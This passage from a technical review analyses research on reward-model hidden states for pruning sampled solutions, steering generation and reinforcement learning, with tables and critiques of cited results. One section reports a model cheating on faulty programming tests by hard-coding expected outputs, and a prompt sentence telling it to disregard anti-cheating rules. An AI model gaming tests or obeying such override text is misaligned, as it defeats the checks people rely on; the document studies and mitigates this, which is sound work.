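The averages also roughly show when the filter acts. On MATH, it discards 65.6% of the solutions and saves 55.6% of the tokens. If discarded and surviving solutions have the same average length, about 85% of each discarded solution was unwritten at the first negative score. On GSM8K, the figure is about 71%. If discarded solutions are longer, the filter acts somewhat later. Even so, many decisions on MATH come before most of the reasoning, so the filter can't mainly be catching errors as they happen. It may be responding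 to an unpromising approach or to the problem's difficulty.

The savings don't include the computation used by the reward model, a separate 7B model that has to read every token. A language model does about as much arithmetic to read a token as to write one, and the model that writes the solutions is the same size. With the filter, that model writes 44.4% of the original tokens on MATH, and the reward model reads each token it writes. The total is about 89% of the original arithmetic, so the saving shrinks from 56% to 11%. On GSM8K, the total is 149%, so filtering takes about 50% more computation than finishing every solution.

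The comparison is more favourable when measured in time, because a model can process a block of tokens at once but has to generate them one by one. For example, checking once every 100 tokens would be much faster than checking after every token, but the model could generate up to 99 unnecessary tokens per discarded solution.

*Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) reports gross and net savings separately for this kind of method. Suppose a full solution takes $B$ tokens, the system stops after $s$ tokens, and the checks themselves generate $p$ tokens:

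$$\text{gross savings} = \frac{B-s}{B}, \qquad \text{net savings} = \frac{B-s-p}{B}$$

The similarity filter generates no text during its checks, so its two figures would be equal under this definition. A fair account of the filter would also have to include the compute it uses for reading.

A system can also save tokens without judging quality at all. If one answer already has 26 of 50 possible votes, the remaining samples can't change the result. Li and Li generalised this rule and saved 28% to 30% of the samples in votes of 16, without changing a single outcome. Adaptive Consistency is less strict and stops sampling once the leading answer is unlikely to lose. In tests by Park, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Funnel of Thoughts*, it cut the computation spent on attention by 56.5% compared with a vote of 32. Accuracy was 94.3%, compared with 94.4% for the full vote. (Attention is the part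 of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones, and its cost grows with the square of the length.)

These methods draw samples one after another, which can take longer than drawing them in parallel. But they need no reward model, and they would probably save a lot of computation on GSM8K, where most samples agree. Voting over 50 complete solutions every time is therefore a weak baseline for measuring the filter's savings.

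### Choosing the goal state

Nath and colleagues kept the trained reward model unchanged and built goal states from 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 30,000 preferred solutions, with three random selections of each size. With more examples, the filter discarded more solutions, but the share of correct solutions among those it kept stayed about the same.

They count this as better performance, but the filter mainly saves tokens. If fewer solutions survive and the same share of them is correct, the filter is also discarding more correct ones. They don't report the accuracy of the vote for these goal states, so it's unclear how many examples the accuracy gain requires.

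Nath and colleagues found that goal states worked less well when they included rejected solutions. They tested some made only from rejected solutions and others made by adding up to 30,000 rejected solutions to preferred ones. The effect should depend on the direction of the bad solutions' hidden states. If their average pointed exactly opposite to that of the good ones and had the same length, adding a few would shorten the goal state without changing its direction. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the filter wouldn't change until half of the examples were bad. Real bad solutions are more varied, so they can also change the goal state's direction. A few bad examples could have a large effect in steering, where the prototype has only 20.

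The goal state normally averages hidden states at the final token. Using a random token from the solution instead gave these results:

| Token used | GSM8K, vote accuracy | GSM8K, share correct | MATH, vote accuracy | MATH, share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final | 86.0% | 84.0% | 59.6% | 52.0% |
| Random | 85.9% | 81.8% | 57.3% | 45.3% |

Filtering works better with the final token than with random tokens, especially on MATH, probably because the final token's hidden state reflects the whole solution. But even with random tokens, filtering beats unfiltered voting, which scores 84.8% and 55.6%. The direction shared by good solutions seems to be present throughout them, which is the aim of the contrastive loss.

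### STEP: scoring the generator's own hidden states

A filter can avoid the cost of a separate reward model by using the hidden states of the model that writes the solutions, which already exist. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden States as Early Signals*, did this with a method called STEP:

1. At the end of each reasoning step, which a blank line marks, take the last layer's hidden state.
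2. Pass it through a small two-layer network that estimates whether the final answer will be correct.
3. Average these estimates over all the steps so far.
4. When the GPU's memory is full, discard the solution with the lowest average.
5. Take a vote among the finished solutions, giving more weight to those with higher scores.

STEP trains a scorer for each language model on 5,000 correct and 5,000 incorrect solutions to problems from HMMT, a student mathematics competition. Each step gets the label of its whole solution, so the labels are as crude as those in the goal-conditioned loss. Unlike that loss, STEP uses ordinary classification and doesn't change the language model.

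The table compares STEP with a plain vote, with 64 initial solutions in both cases:

| Model | Test | Plain vote | STEP | Tokens saved | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | AIME 2025 | 86.7% | 88.3% | 22% | 53% |
| Qwen3 4B | HMMT 2024–25 | 57.9% | 64.2% | 38% | 58% |
| Qwen3 4B | GPQA | 68.1% | 68.5% | 5% | 12% |
| DeepSeek 8B | AIME 2025 | 83.3% | 85.0% | 41% | 61% |
| DeepSeek 8B | HMMT 2024–25 | 62.9% | 66.3% | 46% | 63% |
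| DeepSeek 8B | GPQA | 67.1% | 68.2% | 13% | 22% |
| Phi-4 14B | AIME 2025 | 86.7% | 87.5% | 51% | 69% |
| Phi-4 14B | HMMT 2024–25 | 65.9% | 67.1% | 58% | 74% |
| Phi-4 14B | GPQA | 76.3% | 76.7% | 42% | 59% |

Accuracy rises in all nine rows, though many of the gains are below two points. The time savings are larger than the token savings because, when many long solutions fill the GPU's memory, the server suspends some and resumes them later. On HMMT 2025, the DeepSeek model spent 1,526 seconds waiting and 1,256 seconds writing for the plain vote, compared with no time waiting and 1,024 seconds writing with STEP. Discarding random solutions whenever memory filled up would also have removed the waiting, so most of the time saved here doesn't depend on the quality of the scorer.

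The accuracy gains seem to come from the weighted vote rather than from discarding solutions early. When the DeepSeek model finished all 64 solutions to each HMMT 2025 problem, a plain vote was correct on 70.0% of problems and a vote weighted by STEP's scores on 75.8%. With early discarding, STEP was correct on 73.3%. The weighted vote over all the solutions was at least as accurate as STEP with discarding in all six combinations of model and test that Liang and colleagues compared. As in the tests by Nath and colleagues, good scores improved the vote even when every solution was finished. Discarding solutions early saves computation but slightly reduces accuracy.

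Weighting votes by STEP's scores also outperformed weighting them by a 7B process reward model's scores in all six comparisons. Part of this advantage may come from the training data, because each STEP scorer was trained on solutions from the same model whose solutions it later scored.

### STOP and other ways to judge an unfinished solution

Bi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Cut Your Losses! Learning to Prune Paths Early for Efficient Parallel Reasoning*, compared several methods under the same conditions. A language model writes the first 2,048 tokens of 64 solutions, then each method picks eight to finish. They tested four signals:

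- **Text similarity** discards solutions that resemble others.
- **Confidence** uses the probabilities that the model gives to its own tokens.
- **An external reward model** reads the text and scores it.
- **STOP**, their own method, appends a few special tokens to the unfinished solution and reads a score from the resulting hidden state. A small trained adapter changes how the model processes these tokens but leaves its normal writing unchanged.

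Token savings barely distinguish the methods, because finishing only eight of 64 solutions saves many tokens even if the eight are chosen at random. For a 7B model on AIME 2024, where a full solution averages about 10,400 tokens, a random choice would save about 70%. STOP saved 72%. The external reward model saved 53%, apparently because Bi and colleagues count the tokens it has to read.

The useful comparison is therefore the percentage of the eight chosen solutions that are correct. The table shows this percentage averaged over four sets of competition problems. Choosing at random would, on average, match the first column of results.

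| Model | No selection | Text similarity | Confidence | External reward model | External model, retrained | STOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen 1.5B | 24.7 | 24.0 | 26.4 | 25.8 | 27.7 | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 7B | 42.3 | 41.0 | 43.5 | 42.1 | 43.4 | 47.0 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 8B | 68.4 | 68.2 | 68.6 | 69.5 | 69.6 | 71.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 65.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 | 64.3 | 65.0 | 69.0 |

Most methods do little better than a random choice after 2,048 tokens, and text similarity does slightly worse. STOP improves on it by three to five points.

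Some of STOP's advantage comes from better labels. Bi and colleagues had the language model continue each training example 32 times and used the share of correct endings as the label. This took 38 to 76 hours on eight H100 GPUs for each language model. Retraining the external model on these labels improved it by about one point on average, while STOP leads the original external model by 3.7 points. The labels therefore explain about a quarter of that lead, and the rest presumably comes from access to the hidden states and other design differences.

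A second ablation tests more directly whether training should reshape hidden states. Bi and colleagues removed the adapter and used a linear classifier on the model's ordinary hidden states. For the 1.5B model on AIME 2024, 31.7% of the solutions chosen by this classifier were correct, compared with 36.7% with the adapter and 30.1% without selection. Adapting the states to judging thus made a large difference. This supports the idea behind the contrastive loss, although STOP uses a classification loss. Training the same adapter with a contrastive loss would be a good test of this idea on newer models.

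A higher share of correct solutions doesn't guarantee a better vote, but GPT-OSS 120B also scored higher on final answers with STOP in the AIMO3 competition. The model had five hours on one GPU to solve 50 problems using tools. It scored 39 without selection, 42 when STOP kept eight of 24 solutions, and 43 when STOP kept eight of 16.

### How much to discard

A stricter filter saves more tokens and usually leaves a higher share of correct solutions, but it leaves fewer solutions for the vote. Nath and colleagues report results only for a threshold of zero, which is the natural midpoint of their loss but may not be the best balance between token savings and accuracy. A threshold of −0.2 would keep every solution that survives at zero and possibly more, but would save fewer tokens.

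The best confidence threshold can differ between models. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) tested DeepConf, which stops generating a solution when the model's confidence falls below a threshold set by trial solutions. An aggressive threshold that would keep only the most confident 10% of trial solutions generally worked better for Qwen3.5 4B, while a lenient one that would keep 90% generally worked better for GPT-OSS 20B.

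The amount of text available also matters. Bi and colleagues varied the share of solutions that STOP kept for the 1.5B model and looked for the most accurate vote at each computing budget:

| Test | Tokens read before the decision | Best share to keep |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 2,048 | 1/2 at small budgets, 1/4 at large ones |
| AIME 2024 | 4,096 | 1/6 to 1/8 |
| GPQA | 512 | 1/8 at small budgets, 1/16 at large ones |
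| GPQA | 1,024 | 1/8 at small budgets, about 1/28 at large ones |

With more text to read, STOP can discard more solutions safely. With a larger budget, there are more solutions to choose from, so losing some correct ones matters less. Bi and colleagues fitted a formula to these results:

$$\frac{1}{\text{share to keep}} = 11{,}700 \cdot \frac{C^{0.46}\, L_{\text{read}}^{0.40}}{L_{\text{full}}^{4.55}}$$

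Here $C$ is the total budget, $L_{\text{read}}$ is the length read before the decision and $L_{\text{full}}$ is the typical length of a full solution, all in units of 1,024 tokens. Doubling the budget reduces the share to keep by about 27%. The exponent for solution length is much less certain, because the fit uses only two sets of questions, one in science and one in mathematics. It implies that the share to keep is more than four times as large for solutions of 12,000 tokens as for solutions of 8,650 tokens, but this difference may reflect the subject as much as the length.

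Discarding too many solutions hurts accuracy most on hard problems, where there are few correct ones. In tests by Park and colleagues, a method that removes similar solutions lowered accuracy from 75.0% to 70.3% on AIME, but only from 96.5% to 96.1% on easier sets.

Funnel of Thoughts reduces the risk of discarding correct solutions by saving the votes of those that have already reached an answer. Among the unfinished solutions, it discards those with the most hesitation words, such as "wait" and "perhaps". Correct solutions took 5,575 tokens on average and incorrect ones 16,128, so many correct solutions finish and have their votes saved before the method would discard them. In 3,580 of 3,600 cases, the method's answer and that of the full vote of 32 solutions were both correct or both incorrect. The method used about half as much computation for attention and 28.8% less computation overall.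 It needs neither a reward model nor hidden states, so it is a strong baseline for filters that use them.

Filtering seems to save the most tokens when compared with a vote over a very large number of solutions. *DeepPrune* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a trained judge to discard unfinished solutions that were likely to reach the same answer as others. This used 66% to 88% fewer tokens than a vote over 512 solutions, with accuracy within about three points. In the paper's preliminary study, more than 80% of pairs of solutions reached the same answer. Much of such a large vote is therefore redundant, and even a filter that is poor at recognising errors could save many tokens.

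## Experiments on steering outputs

Steering changes what a language model writes without retraining it. Nath and colleagues steered Llama 3 8B Instruct with their contrastively trained reward model, and GPT-4 preferred the steered answers to those of a fine-tuned baseline in 55% to 61% of comparisons. But the two systems differ in several ways, so the result doesn't show how much the contrastive loss contributed. Tests of later steering methods, which don't use a contrastively trained reward model, provide more information about steering's drawbacks, such as correct answers becoming wrong and text becoming incoherent.

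### Guided decoding with a prototype

Beam search builds a response piece by piece. At each step, the language model writes several possible continuations, called beams, and the search keeps the best one or the best few. Ordinary beam search ranks them by the model's own probability. Guided decoding also uses a confidence score:

$$\text{score} = \prod_{t} P(s_t \mid s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}) \cdot C(s_t)$$

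Here $s_t$ is the piece of text added at step $t$, $P$ is its probability and $C$ is its confidence score.

In Nath and colleagues' experiment, the confidence score was the cosine similarity between the reward model's representation of the text and a prototype, the average representation of 20 highly rated HelpSteer responses. The reward model was trained on the Helpful-Harmless conversations, so only the prototype contained information about HelpSteer's ratings. The search sampled two continuations at a time, each up to 52 tokens long, and weighted probability and confidence equally.

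According to the paper's main text, all 20 examples score highly on helpfulness, correctness, coherence and complexity. But according to the appendix, the researchers drew 20 at random for each of these qualities, which could mean 80 examples or four prototypes. They left out HelpSteer's fifth rating, verbosity, because they worried that averaging hidden states would lose information about length.

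Suppose the prompt asks what a share of stock is, and the model writes two continuations:

| Continuation | Probability | Similarity to prototype | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that a share is a unit of ownership | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| Also mentions a claim on assets and profits | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 |

The language model ranks the first continuation higher, but the search keeps the second, samples two continuations of it, and multiplies their scores by 0.24.

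The probability of a whole continuation is the product of its token probabilities, so small differences compound. If the average token has a probability of 0.90 in one 52-token continuation and 0.88 in another, the first is 3.2 times as likely. That would outweigh a doubling of the similarity, unless the software corrects for length. Cosines can also be negative, and the product of two negative similarities is positive, so a response with two bad pieces could rank above one with a single bad piece. Nath and colleagues don't describe a correction for either problem.

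### Win rates against a fine-tuned model

For the baseline, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 on the same examples and ran guided decoding with the model's own confidence in each beam. GPT-4 then compared the two systems' answers to 1,790 HelpSteer prompts. It judged each pair five times, and the researchers took the majority verdict.

| Quality | Steered model wins | Baseline wins | Published gain |
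|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 54.8% | 45.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness | 56.1% | 43.9% | 12.2% |
| Coherence | 58.3% | 41.8% | 16.5% |
| Complexity | 60.8% | 39.2% | 21.6% |

The published gains are the gaps between the two win rates, so a gain of 9.6% doesn't mean that answers became 9.6% more helpful. If steering made no difference, each side would win half the time. The steered model's win rate is 4.8 to 10.8 points above that. With 1,790 prompts, the standard error is about 1.2 points, so the random choice of prompts can't explain any of the four results.

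The choice of baseline might explain the steered model's gains. The baseline was fine-tuned on few examples, which can damage a model, and its sample answers are often a single short sentence. One breaks off in the middle and starts again. Nath and colleagues don't report how the original Llama 3 performs without fine-tuning or guidance, so it could be as good as the steered version.

The experiments also didn't include an ordinary reward model as the guide. A prototype made from its hidden states might work too, since CLUE picks better solutions using averages from models that had no contrastive training. Its reward score could also have replaced the similarity. The experiments therefore don't show how much of the advantage, if any, comes from the contrastive loss. A test would need to run the same unmodified Llama 3 under four conditions: no guidance, the contrastive reward model's prototype,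 the ordinary reward model's prototype, and the ordinary reward score.

### Longer answers and the judge

The steered answer is longer than the baseline's in all five examples in the paper. When asked what type of poem a text comes from, the baseline answers in six words and the steered model in 31, adding a definition of a prose poem. Longer answers are usually more complex, and steering's largest gain was in complexity.

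GPT-4 may also have favoured length for its own sake. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that reward models tend to prefer longer, wordier or better formatted responses. Language models used as judges often share this preference. Taking a majority of five votes makes the verdicts more consistent but doesn't remove a bias that affects every vote. Comparing answers of similar length would be a better check.

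The examples also cast some doubt on the wins for correctness and coherence. In one, the baseline wrongly describes an ounce as a unit of volume, while the steered answer gives the right conversions but places the pound in the metric system. On the 2008 financial crisis, the steered answer states the same misconception three times, yet Nath and colleagues consider it the more coherent answer. When asked to correct the spelling in a passage about slot machines, the steered model copies several misspelled words.

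### Removing formatting bias from a reward model

The guide can have similar biases to the judge. If highly rated HelpSteer responses are often well formatted, the prototype will point partly towards formatting, and the search will favour it. Sun and colleagues developed a way to remove this preference from a finished reward model by editing its hidden states:

1. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 pairs of responses with the same wording, one with Markdown formatting, such as bold text and headings, and one in plain text.
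2. Sparse autoencoders converted the reward model's hidden states into features. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that describes a hidden state with a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once.
3. The researchers picked the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to formatting. One of them detects the asterisks that mark bold text.
4. When the reward model scores a new response, the method sets these features to zero and rebuilds the hidden states from the rest.

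They tested six reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B on RM-Bench. The correct response has better formatting than the incorrect one in Easy pairs, the same formatting in Normal pairs, and worse formatting in Hard pairs. The table shows average accuracy in percent. For the middle column, they skipped the autoencoder and subtracted the average difference between formatted and plain hidden states.

| Pairs | Original models | Average difference subtracted | SteerRM |
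|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 88.1 | 41.7 | 83.0 |
| Normal | 74.2 | 52.1 | 73.1 |
| Hard | 46.2 | 60.8 | 53.5 |

SteerRM gains 7.3 points on Hard pairs and loses 5.1 on Easy ones. The loss on Easy pairs is partly desirable, because the original models got some of them right because of the formatting. Normal pairs are a better measure of the unwanted loss, which is about one point. But much of the bias remains, since the gap between Easy and Hard only shrinks from 42 points to 30.

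Subtracting the average difference reduces accuracy on Normal pairs almost to chance. Sun and colleagues conclude that this difference mixes formatting with information about quality. The subtraction may also be too strong, because changes in early layers carry over to later ones, and the method subtracts again in each layer it edits. Either way, prototypes call for caution because they are also averages of whole hidden states and can include more than the intended quality.

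The features don't transfer safely between reward models. When the researchers applied features chosen on a Skywork model to Tulu, another reward model, Tulu's accuracy on Normal pairs fell from 73.8% to 63.4%. With features chosen on Tulu itself, its accuracy was 73.6%.

SteerRM also improved a version of GRM, Yang and colleagues' reward model that keeps its ability to generate text. Accuracy rose from 39.1% to 44.8% on Hard pairs and barely changed on Normal pairs. None of these reward models was trained with a contrastive loss on its hidden states. Sun and colleagues measured only the models' scores, so we don't know whether the edited models would guide a generator better.

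### Gradient ascent on a latent reward

*Latent Reward Steering* (Li, Zhu et al., 2026) changes the language model's hidden states during generation, whereas guided decoding can only choose among continuations that the model generates. The experiments mainly use Open-Reasoner-7B, a model trained for mathematical reasoning, and a sparse autoencoder that represents each hidden state at layer 20 with only ten features.

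A small reward model learned to predict from these features whether a solution would end in the correct answer. Its training used ordinary classification, with the final result as the label at every token, and no contrastive loss. During generation, the method steps in when the predicted reward is low or the language model was unsure of the previous token. It then moves the features $z$ in the direction that increases the reward $R$ fastest:

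$$z \leftarrow z + \alpha \, \frac{\nabla R(z)}{\|\nabla R(z)\|}$$

The constant α sets the length of each step. If two features are at (0.20, 0.50), the gradient is (3, 4) and α is 0.1, one step moves the features to (0.26, 0.58). After several steps, the method converts the total change back into a change in the hidden state, and the model continues writing.

The table shows accuracy in percent. AMC is an American mathematics competition, and IneqMath consists of problems about inequalities.

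| Test | Original model | Five worked examples in the prompt | Steering every token | Selective steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 79.4 | 81.0 | 83.0 | 83.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 16.7 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 26.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32.3 | 38.4 | 30.8 | 39.4 |
| AMC 2023 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 45.0 | 60.0 |
| IneqMath | 46.0 | 48.0 | 52.0 | 60.0 |

Selective steering scored higher than the original model on all six tests, though its ten-point gain on AIME is only three problems. Putting worked examples in the prompt did nearly as well as selective steering on GPQA and better on AMC. Steering every token lowered accuracy on two tests, and with a 1.5B model it lowered accuracy on five of the six.

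Steering led the model to correct an incomplete count in one AIME problem. Nine players each choose chocolate, vanilla or strawberry, with chocolate the most popular and strawberry the least, and the task is to count the possible assignments. The original model counted only those with a 5–3–1 split. The steered model rechecked the cases and also included 6–2–1 and 4–3–2.

Steering also makes some correct solutions wrong. In a sample of 398 problems, it changed 17.3% of all answers from wrong to right and 7.8% from right to wrong, for a net gain of 9.5 points. The original model solved only 35.2% of these problems, so steering fixed 27% of its wrong answers and ruined 22% of its correct ones. At those rates, steering would reduce accuracy for any model that starts above about 55%. But the rates must depend on difficulty, because accuracy on MATH-500 rose from a much higher starting point.

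When a small change redirects a long solution, some wrong answers will become right by luck. The main results don't compare steering with random changes of the same size, which would show how much the reward model's direction matters. Steering also increased the average time per problem from 115 to 156 seconds, even though it changed only 28% of tokens.

### Steering vectors against reward hacking

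A steering vector is a fixed direction in a model's hidden-state space that researchers add or subtract as the model generates text. This method requires no reward model. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, used such vectors to discourage cheating by Qwen3.5-27B. The tasks came from ImpossibleBench, a set of programming problems with faulty tests that a program can pass only by cheating, for example by hard-coding the expected outputs.

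The first kind of vector came from 24 labelled transcripts. Meek and colleagues averaged the hidden states in passages where the model decides to cheat and subtracted the average for the rest of the same transcript. They did the same for passages where it declines to cheat, scaled both results to length 1 and took the difference.

The "cheat" and "decline" directions had a cosine similarity of 0.35, probably because both kinds of passage occur when the model is about to finish. Taking the difference between the directions removes what they share. The HelpSteer prototype averages only good responses, so it lacks this correction, although the contrastive loss should already have reduced what good and bad responses have in common in the reward model.

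Gradient descent adjusted the second kind of vector to make sentences such as "I should not hack the tests" more likely and 108 sentences about cheating less likely. This training contrasts good and bad text directly, but it changes only one vector, not the model's weights.

There are two ways to apply a vector. Addition shifts every hidden state by the same amount. Capping acts only on hidden states that go too far in the unwanted direction $v$:

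$$h \leftarrow h - \max(0,\; v \cdot h - \tau)\, v$$

With a cap τ of −8, a hidden-state component of −5 along $v$ drops to −8, while a component of −10 doesn't change.

The table shows some of the settings tested, with 60 runs each on the faulty tasks and on the original versions with working tests:

| Intervention | Cheated on faulty tasks | Submitted honestly | Solved original tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
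| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Written rules in the prompt | 2% | 78% | 77% |
| Averaged vector, capping | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Averaged vector, addition | 2% | 88% | 70% |
| Trained vector, capping | 2% | 75% | 63% |
| Trained vector, addition | 0% | 92% | 82% |

All the interventions nearly eliminate cheating, but their effect on ability is uncertain. The 90% confidence interval for the original solve rate runs from 65% to 83%, so the test could easily miss a loss of several points. The rise to 82% may also be chance, since two other strengths of the same vector gave 77% and 72%.

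Rules written in the prompt worked about as well as steering and are much simpler to use. Meek and colleagues argue that prompts are fragile, and found that adding a sentence that told the model to disregard such rules removed most of the benefit. They didn't test the steered models this way, so their results don't show that steering is more robust.

The loss of fluency is clearer outside programming. On 309 written tasks from School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of prompts with flawed grading rules that the model can exploit, the unsteered model cheated 42% of the time and gave degenerate answers 4% of the time. The strongest trained vector, which used example sentences adapted to these tasks, cut cheating to 6% but raised degenerate answers to 11%. The averaged vector cut cheating only to 28% but lowered degenerate answers to 1%.

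### Contrastive training of the generator

A contrastive loss can also separate good and bad behaviour in the language model that writes the responses. This changes the model's weights, so it isn't steering in the strict sense, but it needs no added vector or reward model when the model is in use. In 2025, safety researchers applied a triplet loss in this way:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{triplet}} = \max\big(0,\; d(a,p) - d(a,n) + m\big)$$

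Here $d$ is the distance between two hidden states, $m$ is a margin, and $a$, $p$ and $n$ are the anchor, positive and negative. If the positive is 0.5 from the anchor, the negative is 0.8 from it and the margin is 1, the loss is 0.7. The loss reaches zero when the negative is at least 1 farther from the anchor than the positive is, and the triplet then stops influencing training.

For safety, the positives are hidden states of harmless text and the negatives are hidden states of harmful text. The margin makes the loss easier to satisfy than the goal-conditioned loss, which always rewards further separation. But the new weights affect every prompt, so tests must check the model's ordinary abilities and whether it still answers harmless questions that resemble harmful ones.

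### Limiting the deviation from the original model

Strong steering can push hidden states into regions where the model no longer writes well. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Their method, MISVO, works on one prompt at a time:

1. The model writes 16 responses, and a reward model scores them.
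2. For each token position, the method adjusts a vector that it adds to the last hidden state, so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The penalty limits this vector.
3. The model writes 16 new responses with the adjusted vectors, and the process repeats for 16 rounds.
4. The system returns the response with the highest score from any round.

An obvious penalty would be the vector's length, but vectors of equal length can have very different effects on the text. MISVO instead approximates the KL divergence from the original model:

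$$\text{penalty per token} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta)$$

Here Δ is the change in each possible token's raw score before the softmax, and the variance weights tokens by their original probabilities. If a token has a probability of 50%, raising its raw score by 1 gives a variance of 0.25 and a penalty of 0.125, close to the true KL divergence of 0.111. For a token with a probability of 0.1%, the same change gives a penalty of only 0.0005. The approximation is accurate for small changes but not for large ones.

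Entesari and colleagues compared several methods on 100 prompts from a human preference dataset, using a 1.2B model. Each method could draw 256 responses per prompt. AISP, an earlier method, tries random changes to the hidden states and favours those with high rewards.

| Method | Best reward | KL from the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 256 samples, no steering | 8.89 | – |
| Steering without a penalty | 9.31 | 162 |
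| AISP | 9.28 | 304 |
| Penalty on the vector's length | 8.39 | 0.9 |
| MISVO | 9.60 | 47.5 |

MISVO gets the highest reward and deviates less than a third as much as steering without a penalty. Its deviation is still large compared with that of choosing the best of 256 samples, which moves the distribution of responses by at most log 256 − 255/256, or about 4.5, on a closely related measure.

In a larger test with 500 prompts and four models, MISVO beat best-of-*n* sampling on all four models and AISP on three. MISVO uses only the scores from an off-the-shelf 0.6B Skywork reward model, so a contrastive loss could help only by making those scores more accurate. The same reward model also judged the results. Entesari and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the scores a limited measure of quality, because some of the gain may come from exploiting the reward model's flaws.

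On programming problems, where the reward was the share of unit tests passed, MISVO raised the pass rate from 70.3% to 73.9% for the 1.2B model and from 73.9% to 76.1% for Gemma 3 4B. The rate for Llama 3 8B stayed at 73.3%. MISVO used the same tests to steer and to choose the final program, so these rates apply only when the tests are available in advance.

Measured fluency barely changed. On the preference prompts, all four models gave slightly less repetitive responses than with best-of-*n* sampling. Coherence fell from 0.671 to 0.654 for the smallest model and stayed about the same for the others. This coherence score is the SimCSE similarity between prompt and response, so it mainly measures whether a response stays on topic and can miss awkward or false sentences.

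MISVO's clearest drawback is that it takes more time and memory. For the 1.2B model, it took 49 seconds per prompt and used 10.7 GB of memory, compared with 24 seconds and 3.7 GB for best-of-256 sampling. The comparison gave each method the same number of samples, but plain sampling could draw about 500 in the time MISVO took.

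## Reinforcement learning with contrastively trained reward signals

Training a policy is a hard test for a reward model because the policy can learn to exploit flaws in the scores. In mathematics, Nath and colleagues found that a policy trained with their contrastive reward model solved on average 1.7 percentage points more problems than one trained with an ordinary reward model. Work from 2026 uses hidden states in other ways, without training the reward model itself with a contrastive loss. Using them to detect suspect responses greatly reduced reward hacking, and making the hidden states of correct solutions more similar raised accuracy in mathematics by about four to six points. Rewarding correct solutions for resembling each other raised average accuracy by at most 1.4 points.

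### How PPO uses the scores

In PPO, the policy writes a response to each prompt in a batch, and the reward model scores it. Another network, the value model, predicts the score from the prompt and the text so far. The advantage $A$ is roughly the actual score minus this prediction. If the value model expects 0.8 and the response scores 1.4, the advantage is 0.6 and PPO makes the response's tokens more likely. If the response scores 0.3, PPO makes them less likely. For each token, PPO maximises

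$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big)$$

where ρ is the token's new probability divided by its old one. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token with a positive advantage has a probability of 0.10. Raising the probability above 0.12 then brings no further benefit, so a single batch can't change the policy too much. The updated policy writes new responses and the cycle repeats, usually with a KL penalty that limits the total drift from the starting model.

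### Steadier training with SimCSE

Wang and colleagues ran PPO with their contrastively trained reward models and left out the KL penalty, which makes weaknesses in a reward model easier to see. Rewards during training were steadier than with an ordinary reward model. GPT-4 Turbo compared the policies' answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and slightly preferred those from the contrastive versions. SimCSE applied to whole responses did best overall, ahead of SwAV and the versions that compare differences.

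A steady reward curve is weak evidence of a better reward model. Different reward models score on different scales, so the same change in quality may look larger on one curve than on another. In the same paper, correcting or softening doubtful preference labels also steadied PPO, with an effect similar to that of contrastive training. With the ordinary reward model, the policy's KL divergence from the starting model rose fast and erratically late in training, while with the cleaned labels it rose in a straight line.

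The slight preference for the contrastive versions may be due to chance. The paper's helpfulness test uses 100 random prompts, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about five percentage points.

### PPO and DPO in mathematics

Nath and colleagues started from the Code Llama model whose solutions they had used in the AUROC tests. They trained it with PPO for one pass over 49,815 problems from GSM8K, MATH and MathQA, a larger set of word problems. The settings were the same for both reward models. They also trained a policy with DPO, which learns directly from preference pairs. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over four runs for the trained policies:

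| Test set | Starting model | DPO | PPO, ordinary reward model | PPO, contrastive reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.9 | 80.1 | 79.3 | 80.5 |
| MATH | 43.6 | 44.8 | 43.4 | 45.1 |
| algebra222 | 65.6 | 64.8 | 65.8 | 70.9 |
| GSM-Hard | 60.1 | 59.9 | 61.1 | 62.7 |
| ASDiv | 77.7 | 76.9 | 77.4 | 79.5 |
| MAWPS | 93.5 | 90.3 | 91.6 | 93.6 |
| SVAMP | 79.6 | 76.6 | 78.5 | 81.2 |

The average gain of 1.7 points over the ordinary reward model gives larger test sets more weight. The 95% confidence intervals of the two PPO versions don't overlap on any of the seven sets. But the four runs differ only in the value model's starting weights and the order of the data. They share two reward models, so they can't show whether a second ordinary reward model would have done better.

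PPO with the ordinary reward model's scores lowered accuracy on four of the seven datasets. With the contrastive model's scores, accuracy rose on all seven, though by only 0.1 points on MAWPS.

DPO scored about the same as the contrastive version on GSM8K and MATH. On the other five sets, it scored 2.6 to 6.1 points lower and did worse than the starting model on all of them. Nath and colleagues cite earlier research in which DPO also did poorly on unfamiliar data. The contrastive loss explains only part of this gap, because PPO with the ordinary reward model also beat DPO on all five sets, by 0.5 to 1.9 points. PPO trains on solutions the policy has just generated, while DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs.

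No run rewarded the policy for reaching the correct final answer, which a simple program could have checked. Such a run would show how much of the possible improvement each reward model achieved.

### Why the gain is smaller than the AUROC gain

The contrastive loss raised AUROC by 0.05 on GSM8K and 0.09 on MATH. These gains can't be compared directly with the 1.7-point gain in accuracy, because AUROC measures how well a reward model ranks existing solutions, while raising accuracy requires the policy to write better ones.

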